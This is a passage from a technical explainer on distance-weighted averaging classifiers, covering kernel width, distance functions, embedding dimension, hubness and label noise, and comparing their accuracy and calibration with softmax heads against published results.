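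They conclude that narrower kernels generally work better, until training fails. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because narrowing from 0.1 to 0.05 gains about three points, but 0.05 and 0.03 differ by less than half a point, which is little for a single trial at each width. The gain also appears with a single neighbour, where σ cannot affect the vote, which shows that σ also shaped the embedding during training.

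Both extremes are bad because of how they affect the gradient. As the previous section showed, training pushes an embedding with a strength proportional to $(1-p_i)/\sigma$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct label. Suppose an instance has just two voters, at squared distances 0.2 and 0.6. The vote is correct if the nearer one has the right label and wrong otherwise.

| σ | $(1-p_i)/\sigma$ if the vote is correct | $(1-p_i)/\sigma$ if the vote is wrong |
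|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 8.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 19.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 50 |

At σ = 0.5, the network receives almost as large a correction for instances it already classifies correctly as for those it gets wrong. At 0.02, it receives effectively no correction for correctly classified instances and a huge one for misclassified instances. Early in training, when most votes are wrong, nearly every instance produces a huge correction whose direction depends on the votes of very few training instances. This is probably why training failed at 0.02, though Wu and colleagues don't give a reason.

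Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding*, analysed the same effect for softmax heads with embeddings and class vectors of length 1. They add that at a low temperature, correctly classified instances close to the decision boundary are pushed too weakly to move away from it, so the classes remain spread out. They therefore train at a low or medium temperature until the network converges, then continue at a higher one. This gave better or comparable results on standard tests of learned distances. The method does not depend on the softmax head, so one could try it on a DWAC, but tighter classes are not always an improvement when the training instances that vote also serve as the explanation.

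### Weights that depend on rank

A narrow kernel is not the only way to limit distant votes. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, took pretrained image encoders as they were, stored the embeddings of the ImageNet training images, and let the nearest neighbours vote under four weighting rules. Three of the rules are the same kernel at different widths. With embeddings of length 1, equal votes correspond to an infinite σ, weights of $\exp(-\text{cosine distance})$ to σ = 1, and the usual softmax weighting with temperature 0.07 to σ = 0.07. The fourth rule ignores distances and gives each neighbour a weight of $1/(2+\text{rank})$, so the nearest gets 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. For the largest DinoV2 encoder, the accuracies were:

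| Rule | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 83.2% | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| σ = 1 | 83.3% | 82.7% | 81.5% |
| σ = 0.07 | 83.5% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Rank | 83.5% | 83.6% | 83.3% |

Under the first three rules, accuracy falls as more neighbours vote, and it falls faster with a wider kernel. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these rules give distant neighbours too much weight. With rank weights, accuracy is nearly constant. On the largest CLIP encoder, it rose from 79.3% with 10 neighbours to 79.7% with 30 and stayed there up to 100, while accuracy with σ = 0.07 dropped to 78.2%. At its best number of neighbours, though, σ = 0.07 matched rank weights on the DinoV2 encoder, at 83.6%. The main benefit of rank weights is that accuracy hardly depends on the number of neighbours.

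The result may not carry over to a DWAC, whose embedding has been trained for the vote. Wu and colleagues, who did train for it, got very similar accuracy with any number of neighbours from 5 to 50. Geirhos and colleagues also report that temperatures other than 0.07 do worse, but when they picked the best number of neighbours for each temperature, accuracy barely changed over a range of temperatures. Letting fewer instances vote seems to partly make up for a kernel that is too wide.

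Rank weights can't be used to detect unusual inputs or to train a DWAC's network. With 100 neighbours, the effective number is about 28 for every input, whether it sits in the middle of a cluster or far from everything. A small movement of an embedding usually changes no ranks, so the gradient is zero.

Two other ways to cut off distant votes are to count only the $k$ nearest neighbours or to use a kernel that is zero beyond a certain distance. *Models Parametric Analysis via Adaptive Kernel Learning* (2025) points out that a vote among exactly $k$ neighbours can jump even when the kernel is smooth, because one instance drops out as soon as another becomes closer. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* uses kernels that are zero beyond the chosen width, and suggests cutting off the Gaussian there. An input with no instance within that width gets no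 votes, so the program needs a rule for this case.

### Squared or plain distance

The Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance in the exponent. Wang and Sabuncu, and Ye and colleagues by default, use the plain distance, with weights of $\exp(-\text{distance}/\tau)$. Here too a network that doesn't normalise its embeddings can learn the width, and multiplying them by $c$ divides τ by $c$ rather than by $c^2$. Wang and Sabuncu accordingly trained with τ = 1 throughout. The two kernels differ in shape:

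| Distance | Squared distance, σ = 1/2 | Plain distance, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.018 |

With the plain distance, each extra unit of distance divides the weight by the same factor, wherever the instance lies. With the squared distance, which the Gaussian kernel uses, this factor is close to 1 near the input and grows with distance. The Gaussian kernel therefore gives all very close instances nearly equal weight and distant ones almost none. The plain distance distinguishes a near-duplicate more clearly from other close instances but gives distant instances more weight. On the five instances, it gives A a probability of 0.52 and an effective number of 4.6, so the weights are slightly closer to equal than with the Gaussian kernel.

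The evidence favours the plain distance by a small margin. Ye and colleagues ranked five distance functions on each of 45 tables, with 1 as the best rank. On the 27 classification tables, the plain distance had an average rank of 2.59 and the squared distance 2.63, practically a tie. On the 18 tables with numerical outcomes, their average ranks were 2.50 and 2.72. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Kernel-Smoothed Machine Translation with Retrieved Examples*, also found the plain distance slightly better. They attribute this to the Gaussian kernel, which tends to give almost no weight to the more distant retrieved examples.

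Cosine similarity did better than either on the classification tables, with an average rank of 2.11. Ye and colleagues' formula for it has no temperature, so the largest weight can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. With ten equally common classes, the highest possible probability is therefore 0.45. This doesn't reduce accuracy, which depends only on which class has the highest probability, but adding a σ would help anyone who needs usable probabilities.

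### Choosing a width and recognising a bad one

For embeddings without normalisation, the simplest approach is to train with σ = 1/2, or τ = 1 for the plain distance, and then retune the width on held-out data with the full support set. Retuning matters because far more instances vote on each prediction than during training. In a batch of 128, 127 instances vote on each label, while the Fashion MNIST classifier uses 54,000.

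More voters call for a narrower kernel. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) gives the usual large-sample condition for the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. With $N$ instances in $K$ dimensions and a width $r$ measured as a distance (so $r=\sqrt{\sigma}$), $r$ should go to zero while $N r^K$, which is proportional to the number of instances within reach, keeps growing. For smooth class probabilities, the squared systematic error grows as $r^4$ and the random error as $1/(N r^K)$. Minimising their sum gives

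$$r \propto N^{-1/(K+4)}$$

With ten dimensions, going from 127 to 54,000 voters reduces $r$ by about 35%, which lowers σ from 0.5 to about 0.21. Trained embeddings form clusters and do not fit this theory well, so the calculation suggests searching smaller values of σ rather than using 0.21 directly.

The search takes little compute because the program calculates the distances from each held-back instance to the support set once, and then recalculates only the kernel values for each candidate width. Wang and Sabuncu tried 100 values of τ between 0.5 and 3 and kept the one with the lowest loss. It is best to compare log losses, because accuracy often barely changes with the width, and then to check that accuracy has not dropped.

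The held-back instances must not be in the support set, because if they vote on themselves, the narrowest kernel always looks best. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that a perfect fit to the training data reveals little about performance on new data. Weighted averages that reproduce every training label exactly can show any type of overfitting, from harmless to catastrophic, depending on one parameter that plays the role of the width. Jiang and colleagues learn the width on the same data that they look up, so they drop the most similar example during training. Translation quality fell dramatically without this step.

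For embeddings of length 1, the kernel width must be chosen correctly before training starts. The ImageNet trial suggests starting near 0.05 for 1,000 classes, and a wider kernel can work with fewer classes.

Sometimes no single width suits all inputs. The system of Jiang and colleagues translates word by word, mixing the translation model's own prediction for each word with a vote among the 16 most similar stored contexts. A narrow kernel with a heavy weight on the vote worked best for specialist texts such as laws, while a wide kernel with a light weight worked best for news, so they trained a small additional layer to set the width for each word. From German to English, this raised the score on news from 25.9 to 27.9 BLEU points, a measure of overlap with human translations, and on specialist texts from 36.6 to 37.4. But when the system also adjusted the mixing weight for each word, the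 learned width added at most 0.4 points. In a DWAC, a separate width for each input would also make kernel values hard to compare between inputs, because the same distance would give different values.

The effective number of instances on held-out data helps to spot a bad width. If it is close to 1 for most inputs, the classifier mostly copies the label of the nearest training instance, and a single mislabelled instance can decide every prediction near it. The classifier also gives many wrong predictions probabilities near 1. If the probabilities for most inputs are close to the class frequencies, the kernel is too wide.

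A wide kernel affects rare classes first. Suppose a class has 1% of the instances and a new input lies exactly on them, while the other 99% are all equally far away. The classifier predicts the rare class only if the squared distance to the other instances exceeds $2\sigma\ln 99$, or about 9.2σ. This threshold is 4.6 at σ = 1/2 and 18.4 at σ = 2. A classifier that never predicts its rarest classes may therefore only need a smaller σ.

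If training has mapped thousands of instances of a class to almost the same point, they get about equal weight at any reasonable width, so a high effective number is not a fault in itself.

A very narrow kernel can also cause a numerical failure. In single precision, $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero, and at σ = 1/2 the kernel reaches that value at a distance of about 10. If an input is that far from every training instance, computing its weights means dividing zero by zero. Subtracting the smallest squared distance from all the squared distances before taking exponentials avoids this and leaves each instance's share of the weight unchanged.

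## Choosing the embedding dimension

The kernel width sets how quickly an instance's vote shrinks with distance. The embedding dimension, the number of outputs of the last linear layer, affects how many instances lie at each distance. If instances are spread evenly around an input, the number within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Doubling the distance multiplies that number by four in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

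The kernel works against this growth. With σ = 1/2, the instances at distance $r$ together contribute a vote proportional to $r^{d-1}e^{-r^2}$, which gives these values for an even spread:

| Dimensions | Share of the vote from within distance 1 | Distance that contributes most | Kernel value at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 15% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
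| 10 | 0.4% | 2.1 | 0.01 |

In two dimensions, nearby training instances contribute most of the total weight. In ten dimensions, most of it comes from the many instances at a distance of about 2, and the few nearest instances that an explanation could list contribute very little. Trained embeddings form clusters, which weakens this effect but does not reverse it.

A larger embedding dimension also makes near and distant points harder to tell apart, as happens with raw inputs in high dimensions. In *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), none of 10,000 distances between points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 300 dimensions is below 20, and most are around 25.

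More dimensions leave more room for the classes. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, and ten such points need nine dimensions. A two-dimensional embedding of ten classes therefore has to place some classes closer together than others, whether or not they are more similar.

### Trials with different dimensions

Card and colleagues trained their Fashion MNIST network with 2, 3, 5 and 10 outputs and compared it with the softmax version. With ten outputs, the two models were equally accurate. The DWAC often needed fewer, but it lost a little accuracy with only two.

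In exchange, a two-dimensional embedding can be plotted directly, so the plot shows the distances that determine the votes. People usually plot high-dimensional embeddings with a method such as t-SNE, which distorts distances, so points that are close in the plot may not be close in the embedding. With a two-dimensional embedding, a reader can mark a new garment on the plot, draw a circle of radius 2 around it, and know that any training instance outside the circle has a kernel value below 0.02. In Card and colleagues' plot, the sandals, sneakers and boots lie close together, and the shirts lie in the middle of the T-shirts, pullovers and other similar classes.

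For 1,000 classes, two dimensions are far too few. Wu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network with four embedding lengths, keeping σ at 0.05 and every embedding at length 1:

| Dimensions | Accuracy with 1 neighbour | Accuracy with 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.83% | 68.01% |
| 64 | 65.32% | 69.54% |
| 128 | 67.39% | 70.59% |
| 256 | 67.54% | 70.71% |

With 30 neighbours, increasing the embedding dimension from 32 to 128 raises accuracy by 2.6 points, and increasing it again to 256 adds 0.1. The validation set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, and the difference between 128 and 256 dimensions is within that error. The 256-dimensional embedding also takes twice the storage of the 128-dimensional one.

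Reducing an embedding's dimension after training works less well. Wu and colleagues reduced the 512 features of the same network, trained with a softmax, to 128 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Accuracy with 30 neighbours fell from 68.41% to 66.26%. Evidently, the directions in which the features vary most are not always the ones that separate the classes.

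On tabular data, allowing a larger embedding dimension improved results, which seems to contradict the usual advice. Ye and colleagues started from a standard implementation of neighbourhood components analysis, whose linear map cannot have more outputs than the table has features. Removing that limit, with no other changes, improved the average rank from 4.40 to 3.71 across 27 classification tables, in a ranking of five versions of the method and an ordinary neural network. This was a larger improvement than they got from a different optimiser, the log loss or weighted voting at test time.

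The extra outputs cannot have made the distances more expressive, because a linear map from 20 features to 200 outputs still puts every row on a 20-dimensional plane, and a map with 20 outputs can produce exactly the same distances. Ye and colleagues conclude that the larger map is easier to optimise. Their result is therefore a reason to avoid giving the last layer too few outputs, but it is little evidence about how many dimensions the data should fill.

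### When a few instances take over the vote

The even spread in the table at the start of this section depends on some instances always lying at the distance that contributes most, but a finite training set may have none there. *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) uses methods from statistical physics to work out when this happens. It assumes that $n$ instances are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and that the kernel is $\exp(\beta\langle h,h_i\rangle)$. On such a sphere, this kernel gives the same weight shares as the Gaussian kernel with $\beta = 1/\sigma$, so the DWAC's σ = 1/2 corresponds to β = 2.

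Let $t$ be the cosine of the angle between the input and an instance, so that $t=1$ means the same direction. In high dimension, the number of instances at cosine $t$ is roughly $n(1-t^2)^{d/2}$, and each has a kernel value of $e^{\beta d t}$. Multiplying the two gives the total vote from that cosine, which peaks at

$$t^* = \frac{\sqrt{1+4\beta^2}-1}{2\beta}$$

The count drops below one instance at $t_{\max} = \sqrt{1-e^{-2\alpha}}$, where $\alpha = \ln(n)/d$. If $t^*$ is below $t_{\max}$, many instances share the vote. If it is above, the peak lies where there are no instances, and the few nearest ones take nearly all the weight. The two are equal at the threshold

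$$\beta_c = e^{2\alpha}\sqrt{1-e^{-2\alpha}}$$

For the 54,000 instances of the Fashion MNIST classifier and β = 2, the formulas give:

| | 10 dimensions | 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.09 | 0.085 |
| Threshold $\beta_c$ | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Cosine at which the vote would peak, $t^*$ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Highest cosine available, $t_{\max}$ | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Effective number of instances | about 140 | about 1.3 |

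The same kernel spreads the weight over more than a hundred training instances in ten dimensions but concentrates it on one or two in 128. Even the nearest instance in 128 dimensions is far from the input, at 78% of the typical distance, compared with 24% in ten dimensions. It still gets most of the weight because the kernel depends on the difference between squared distances, about 155 for the nearest instance and 256 for a typical one, and not on their ratio. An explanation would show one training instance with most of the weight, which looks like strong evidence but only means that every other instance was slightly farther away.

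A wider kernel would spread the vote across more instances again. The threshold for σ is 0.12 in ten dimensions and 2.1 in 128, and for large $d$ it grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. In *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, Hasegawa and Sakai (2025) similarly found that the best temperature for softmax heads grows with the square root of the number of features. But widening the kernel doesn't bring any instance closer. By the formula for $t_{\max}$, it takes about 4,000 instances to have one at cosine 0.9 in ten dimensions, and about $10^{46}$ in 128.

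For embeddings of length 1, the threshold depends much less on the dimension, because typical distances no longer grow with it. With 54,000 instances, the threshold for $1/\sigma$ is about 83 in ten dimensions and 60 in 128. Wu and colleagues use a σ of 0.05, so $1/\sigma$ is 20. Even with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, this is below the threshold at all four of their embedding dimensions, so many instances share the weight.

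These figures are exact only in the limit where $d$ goes to infinity and $n$ grows exponentially in $d$. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan simulated the estimator for 10 to 200 dimensions with α = 0.1, which takes 485 million points at 200 dimensions. In the concentrated case, the average gap between prediction and simulation shrank at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$, so the result for ten dimensions is the less accurate one.

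Trained embeddings depart from the assumptions in a more important way, because training pulls each instance towards others of its class. A new sandal may therefore have a cosine near 1 with thousands of other sandals, whatever the embedding dimension. Embeddings also tend to fill fewer dimensions than they have. The number they fill, called the intrinsic dimension, can be far below the number of outputs.

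*An Oracle Property of the Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator* (Conn and Li, 2017) shows why this helps. With a single width for all directions, the squared error of the estimator falls as $n^{-2/(p+2)}$ for $p$ input variables, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data with ten variables and 4 times as much with two. Conn and Li replace the single width with a matrix chosen by cross-validation, so the kernel can be narrow in one direction and extremely wide in another. They prove that if the outcome depends on only $m$ linear combinations of the variables, the error falls at the rate for $m$ variables, up to a logarithmic factor. The matrix $W$ in a DWAC can likewise shrink a useless direction until all instances coincide along it. The proof covers numerical outcomes and linear combinations, not deep networks, but it explains how a classifier with 128 outputs can do better than the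 figures in the right-hand column suggest.

### Hubs

A uniform sphere is also convenient because no instance is more central than any other. Most data do have central instances, and in high dimension these become near neighbours of a great many inputs. Researchers in music retrieval had already noticed such instances, called hubs, and Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, gave the first thorough account of what causes them. They counted how often each point appears among the five nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always five, but for 10,000 normally distributed points the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19 in 100.

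The cause is easiest to see for standard normal points. In high dimension two such points are almost at right angles, so the squared distance between them is close to the sum of their squared lengths, $\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2$. A shorter point is therefore closer to nearly everything. In 128 dimensions the squared lengths average 128 with a standard deviation of 16. If an instance's squared length is one standard deviation below average, its squared distance to every input falls by 16, which at σ = 1/2 multiplies its kernel value by $e^{16}$, or about nine million. The angles also vary, so this instance does not get the largest weight on every input.

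Real data have several clusters, and hubs tend to lie near their centres. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension. When they reduced the number of features with principal component analysis, the hubs stayed until few features were left, then disappeared quickly. Dimension reduction thus removes hubs only when it also starts to change which points are neighbours.

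Learned embeddings also have hubs. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured them in 17 combinations of datasets and pretrained encoders, using four image encoders and one audio encoder. The 1% of points that appeared most often in lists of five neighbours appeared 4.4 to 16.6 times as often as the average point. Without hubs, this ratio would be slightly above 2. Between 9% and 31% of points appeared in no list. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 reduced the average ratio from 8.8 to 6.0 but did not remove the hubs. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that the inequality in how often points are retrieved keeps growing with dimension in document retrieval for language models.

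These encoders produce 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per input and were not trained for a weighted vote. A DWAC with ten outputs should have much milder hubs, but one with 128 could have serious ones if its embeddings spread across all those dimensions.

Hubs make explanations worse even when the predictions are right. If the same training image appears in the explanations for hundreds of different inputs, a reader learns little about any one of them from seeing it. The image is near those inputs because it is central, so a reader who looks for a specific resemblance will be misled. Other training instances never appear in any explanation, so someone who checks the training data by reading explanations would not notice if they were mislabeled.

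A hub with the wrong label does the most harm, because it votes for that label wherever it appears as a neighbour. Radovanović and colleagues gave less weight to points that often appeared as neighbours of points from other classes, and this improved nearest-neighbour accuracy on the six datasets they show. They also found that the total number of neighbours from different classes depends on how far classes mix within clusters, not on dimension, but that high dimension concentrates these mismatches on a few points. *Query-aware Hub Prototype Learning for Few-Shot 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that hubs are useful when they share the label of the inputs around them. A DWAC that separates its classes well will have mostly hubs of this sort, but they would still make its explanations repetitive.

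A builder can check for hubs by counting how often each training instance appears among the five nearest neighbours of the others. Salvy and colleagues also compared ways of removing hubs. The best method multiplies the distance to each instance by that instance's own factor, which is larger in crowded regions, and repeats this until all instances have equally distant neighbours. It brought the figure for the top 1% down to 1.7, and almost every instance appeared in at least one list. A DWAC would have to use the adjusted distances in the vote itself, with a newly tuned width, because a list based on different distances from the vote would no longer explain the prediction.

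### How dimension changes the effect of wrong labels

Dimension also determines how much a wrong label harms predictions for nearby inputs. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) studied this in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* for the kernel $1/\text{distance}^a$. The kernel is infinite at distance zero, so the classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. They flipped a share $p$ of the labels in a two-class problem and asked how often the classifier misses the true class as the training set grows.

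The answer depends on whether $a$ is above or below $d$. Since the number of instances within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, the $i$-th nearest lies at a distance proportional to $i^{1/d}$ and has a weight proportional to $i^{-a/d}$. With 54,000 instances and $a=10$, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of the nearest instance | Share of the ten nearest | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 94% | Limited: errors stay close to wrong labels |
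| 10 | 9% | 26% | None in the long run |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1% | Possibly severe: distant instances outvote near ones |

For $a$ greater than $d$, a fixed number of neighbours dominates the vote however large the training set is. If that number is three and 1% of the labels are wrong, at most about 3% of inputs have a wrong label among their dominant neighbours. For $a$ smaller than $d$, the distant instances outweigh the near ones because there are so many of them. Barzilai and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier misses a small class in the middle of a large one, and the error rate does not go to zero even when almost no labels are wrong. The error goes to zero only when $a=d$, as Luc Devroye and colleagues showed in 1998.

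In a simulation, Barzilai and colleagues placed 2,000 points on the surface of a ball in three-dimensional space, with a tenth of them in a small cap of the opposite class. The best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface, not 3. People rarely know the intrinsic dimension of their data, so Barzilai and colleagues recommend erring on the high side, because an exponent that is too large does far less harm than one that is too small.

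The Gaussian kernel of a DWAC is finite at distance zero, so the boundary at $a=d$ does not carry over, but the neighbour-counting argument still applies. A width that suits five dimensions can be much too wide or too narrow in 20, so comparing embedding lengths requires retuning the width for each one. When held-out data do not settle the choice of width, the asymmetry is a reason to prefer the narrower kernel.

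### Picking a number

With a handful of classes, one output per class is a sensible start, and Card and colleagues matched the softmax head with that setting. A two-dimensional version is also worth training, because it can be plotted directly and the loss in accuracy may be small enough to accept. For around 1,000 classes, ImageNet results suggest that 128 outputs are enough. For tabular data, the number of outputs is best tuned, and it may exceed the number of features. When two embedding sizes give about the same held-out log loss, the smaller one is preferable because it makes hubs less likely and the neighbour search faster.

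## Comparing accuracy and calibration with a softmax head

Whether weighted averaging reduces accuracy depends on what it replaces. In a network trained from scratch, it replaces a softmax head, and training with one or the other produces different embeddings. It can also replace a linear layer on top of a trained network's frozen embedding, in which case both methods use the same embedding. Results from one situation don't carry over to the other.

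Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet in both situations, with three sizes of the same image network:

| Network | Trained with softmax, softmax head | Trained with softmax, vote of 30 neighbours | Trained for the vote, vote of 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.64% | 68.41% | 70.58% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.27% | 72.32% | 74.43% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 75.09% | 76.67% |

A weighted vote of training instances is about a point less accurate than a softmax head when the embedding was trained for a softmax loss. A network trained for the vote is 0.7 to 1.2 points more accurate than the softmax network.

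The gain is small but probably not due to the choice of test images. The two kinds of network disagreed on 15% of the 50,000 validation images, which puts the sampling error of the difference at 0.17 points or less. The gain could still come from something other than the vote, because the experiment also changed the size and scaling of the features. The voting network uses an embedding of 128 numbers scaled to length 1, while the softmax head of ResNet-50 reads 2,048 unscaled features. The advantage also disappears in top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five most probable. On that measure, the softmax version of ResNet-50 gets 92.93% and the voting version 92.84%.

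### Nine datasets and small networks

Calibration needs a measure of its own. The usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b)-\text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are correct, its gap is 20 percentage points. Card and colleagues used a related measure whose bins adapt to the data, so their figures are best compared with each other rather than with other teams' figures.

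They trained each pair of networks five times, each time with a new division into training and held-back data that both networks shared. These are the averages, in percent:

| Dataset | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, DWAC | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, DWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (table) | 85.1 | 85.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Covertype (table) | 77.4 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lending Club (table) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
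| Fashion MNIST (images) | 92.8 | 92.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 89.8 | 89.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Subjectivity (text) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Stack Overflow (text) | 86.9 | 86.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| IMDB (text) | 90.5 | 90.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Amazon (text) | 74.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The DWAC is less accurate than the softmax model on all nine datasets. Card and colleagues call the accuracies indistinguishable except on Covertype, which is fair for each dataset taken alone, since the other eight gaps are at most 0.3 points and single trials vary by about as much. But if the two heads were equally good, nine gaps in the same direction would turn up in only about one in 256 such experiments. Most likely the DWAC really is less accurate, by around 0.15 points on eight datasets and 1.4 on Covertype. Card and colleagues do not explain the Covertype gap.

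The DWAC is better calibrated than the softmax head on four datasets, including both image datasets, and worse on five, including all three tabular ones. Neither is badly calibrated on any dataset, so on these data calibration is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

The experiments date from 2018. Card and colleagues used small networks because they wanted to show that the change works with many kinds of network, not to reach the best accuracy of the time. The gaps between the columns are therefore more useful today than the accuracies themselves. The other teams discussed here tested the same kind of classifier on different data and with different training schemes, so their results are relevant to the idea but do not replicate these nine comparisons.

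### Fine distinctions and few photographs

The largest differences come from Wang and Sabuncu, who in 2022 trained image networks from random starting weights, three times each. Four of their datasets are fine-grained, meaning that the classes are close relatives such as species of bird or models of aircraft. CIFAR-100 has 100 assorted classes. The table gives results for ResNet-18 in percent, with the full training set voting:

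| Dataset | Training images per class | Error, softmax | Error, vote | ECE, softmax | ECE, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower-102 | 20 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Bird-200 | 29 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Aircraft-100 | 33 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 9.2 |
| Dog-120 | 100 | 37.4 | 38.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 17.7 |

The vote makes fewer errors than the softmax head on the three smallest datasets and slightly more on the other two. It is better calibrated on all four fine-grained datasets but worse calibrated on CIFAR-100. The pattern was the same with a second, deeper network, DenseNet-121, but the calibration gap on CIFAR-100 was wider (17.0 against 10.7).

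On iNaturalist, with 10,000 species and 50 images of each, the differences nearly disappear. A softmax ResNet-50 had an error rate of 43.7% and an ECE of 15.0%, compared with 42.5% and 13.4% for a vote among ten cluster centres per species. The error rates of single runs varied by 1 to 1.4 points, so the gain in accuracy could be noise. With one centre per species, the vote had an ECE of 16.7%, which was worse than the softmax head's.

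The 9.5-point gain on Aircraft-100 is much larger than the noise, but the vote may not account for all of it, because the two networks followed different training schedules. The softmax networks trained for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, which Wang and Sabuncu chose because it gave those networks better results. The voting networks trained for 40,000 steps at 0.001. On the fine-grained sets each step processes 44 images, so training covers 1.76 million images in all, or about 860 passes over the flower photographs, 530 over the aircraft, 300 over the birds and 150 over the dogs. The voting network outperformed the softmax network on flowers, aircraft and birds, the three datasets with the most passes.

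Their experiment with label smoothing shows how much the training recipe matters. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to a little over 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. On Bird-200, it cut the softmax network's error from 49.8% to 45.4%, a bigger improvement than switching to the vote had brought. The vote's error, here with one cluster centre per class, fell from 46.6% to 45.1%, leaving the two nearly tied. On Aircraft-100, smoothing raised the vote's error from 39.9% to 45.8% and shrank its lead from 9.5 points to 3.

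### Calibration after tuning the temperature

Most of the calibration advantage also disappears with a simple correction. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by one number, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. For the vote, the corresponding number is the kernel's τ. Wang and Sabuncu applied it to both heads of ResNet-18, again with one cluster centre per class. ECE, in percent:

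| Dataset | Softmax, before | Vote, before | Softmax, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-200 | 20.2 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Dog-120 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Flower-102 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Aircraft-100 | 24.6 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

A 14-point gap on Bird-200 shrinks to 0.3 points. The vote stays ahead on three of the four datasets, but most of the remaining differences are too small to interpret. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With 15 equally filled bins, chance alone can produce an ECE of up to about 2.7 points on the 3,333 test images of Aircraft-100 and about 2 points on the 5,994 images of Bird-200.

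The vote therefore gives better calibration without any correction, which is useful when there is no held-out data to spare. Wang and Sabuncu suggest that this happens because closely related classes lie near one another in the embedding. A new bird then has neighbours of several species, and the vote is split among them.

Part of the effect may instead come from the small support sets used in training, which make the vote easier than at test time. Suppose a voter of the right species has 100 times the kernel value of any other voter. In a training set of ten voters, one of them right, the correct species gets a probability of 100/109, or 0.92. With one centre for each of 200 species, it gets 100/299, or 0.33. This drop in confidence helps a network that would otherwise be overconfident on new images, but it could make another classifier underconfident. Tuning τ on the support set used at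 test time corrects for the shift in either case.

### Tabular data

Ye and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing ModernNCA against 20 other methods on 300 tables, 200 for classification and 100 for predicting numerical outcomes. They tuned each method's settings on held-out data in up to 100 trials, trained it with 15 random seeds, and counted a win only where a statistical test found a significant difference.

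| Rival | ModernNCA wins | No clear difference | ModernNCA loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 61% | 23% | 15% |
| Same, with ModernNCA's encoding of numerical features | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| TabR, a network that also retrieves neighbours | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 38% | 27% | 35% |

The second row comes closest to comparing heads, because ModernNCA first expands every number into a longer vector and an ordinary network can do the same. A separate test on 45 tables supports the conclusion for classification, where this encoding improved the ordinary network's average rank among six variants only from 4.56 to 4.48, while ModernNCA reached 2.63. For numerical outcomes, the ordinary network with the encoding nearly matched ModernNCA, at 3.33 against 3.22.

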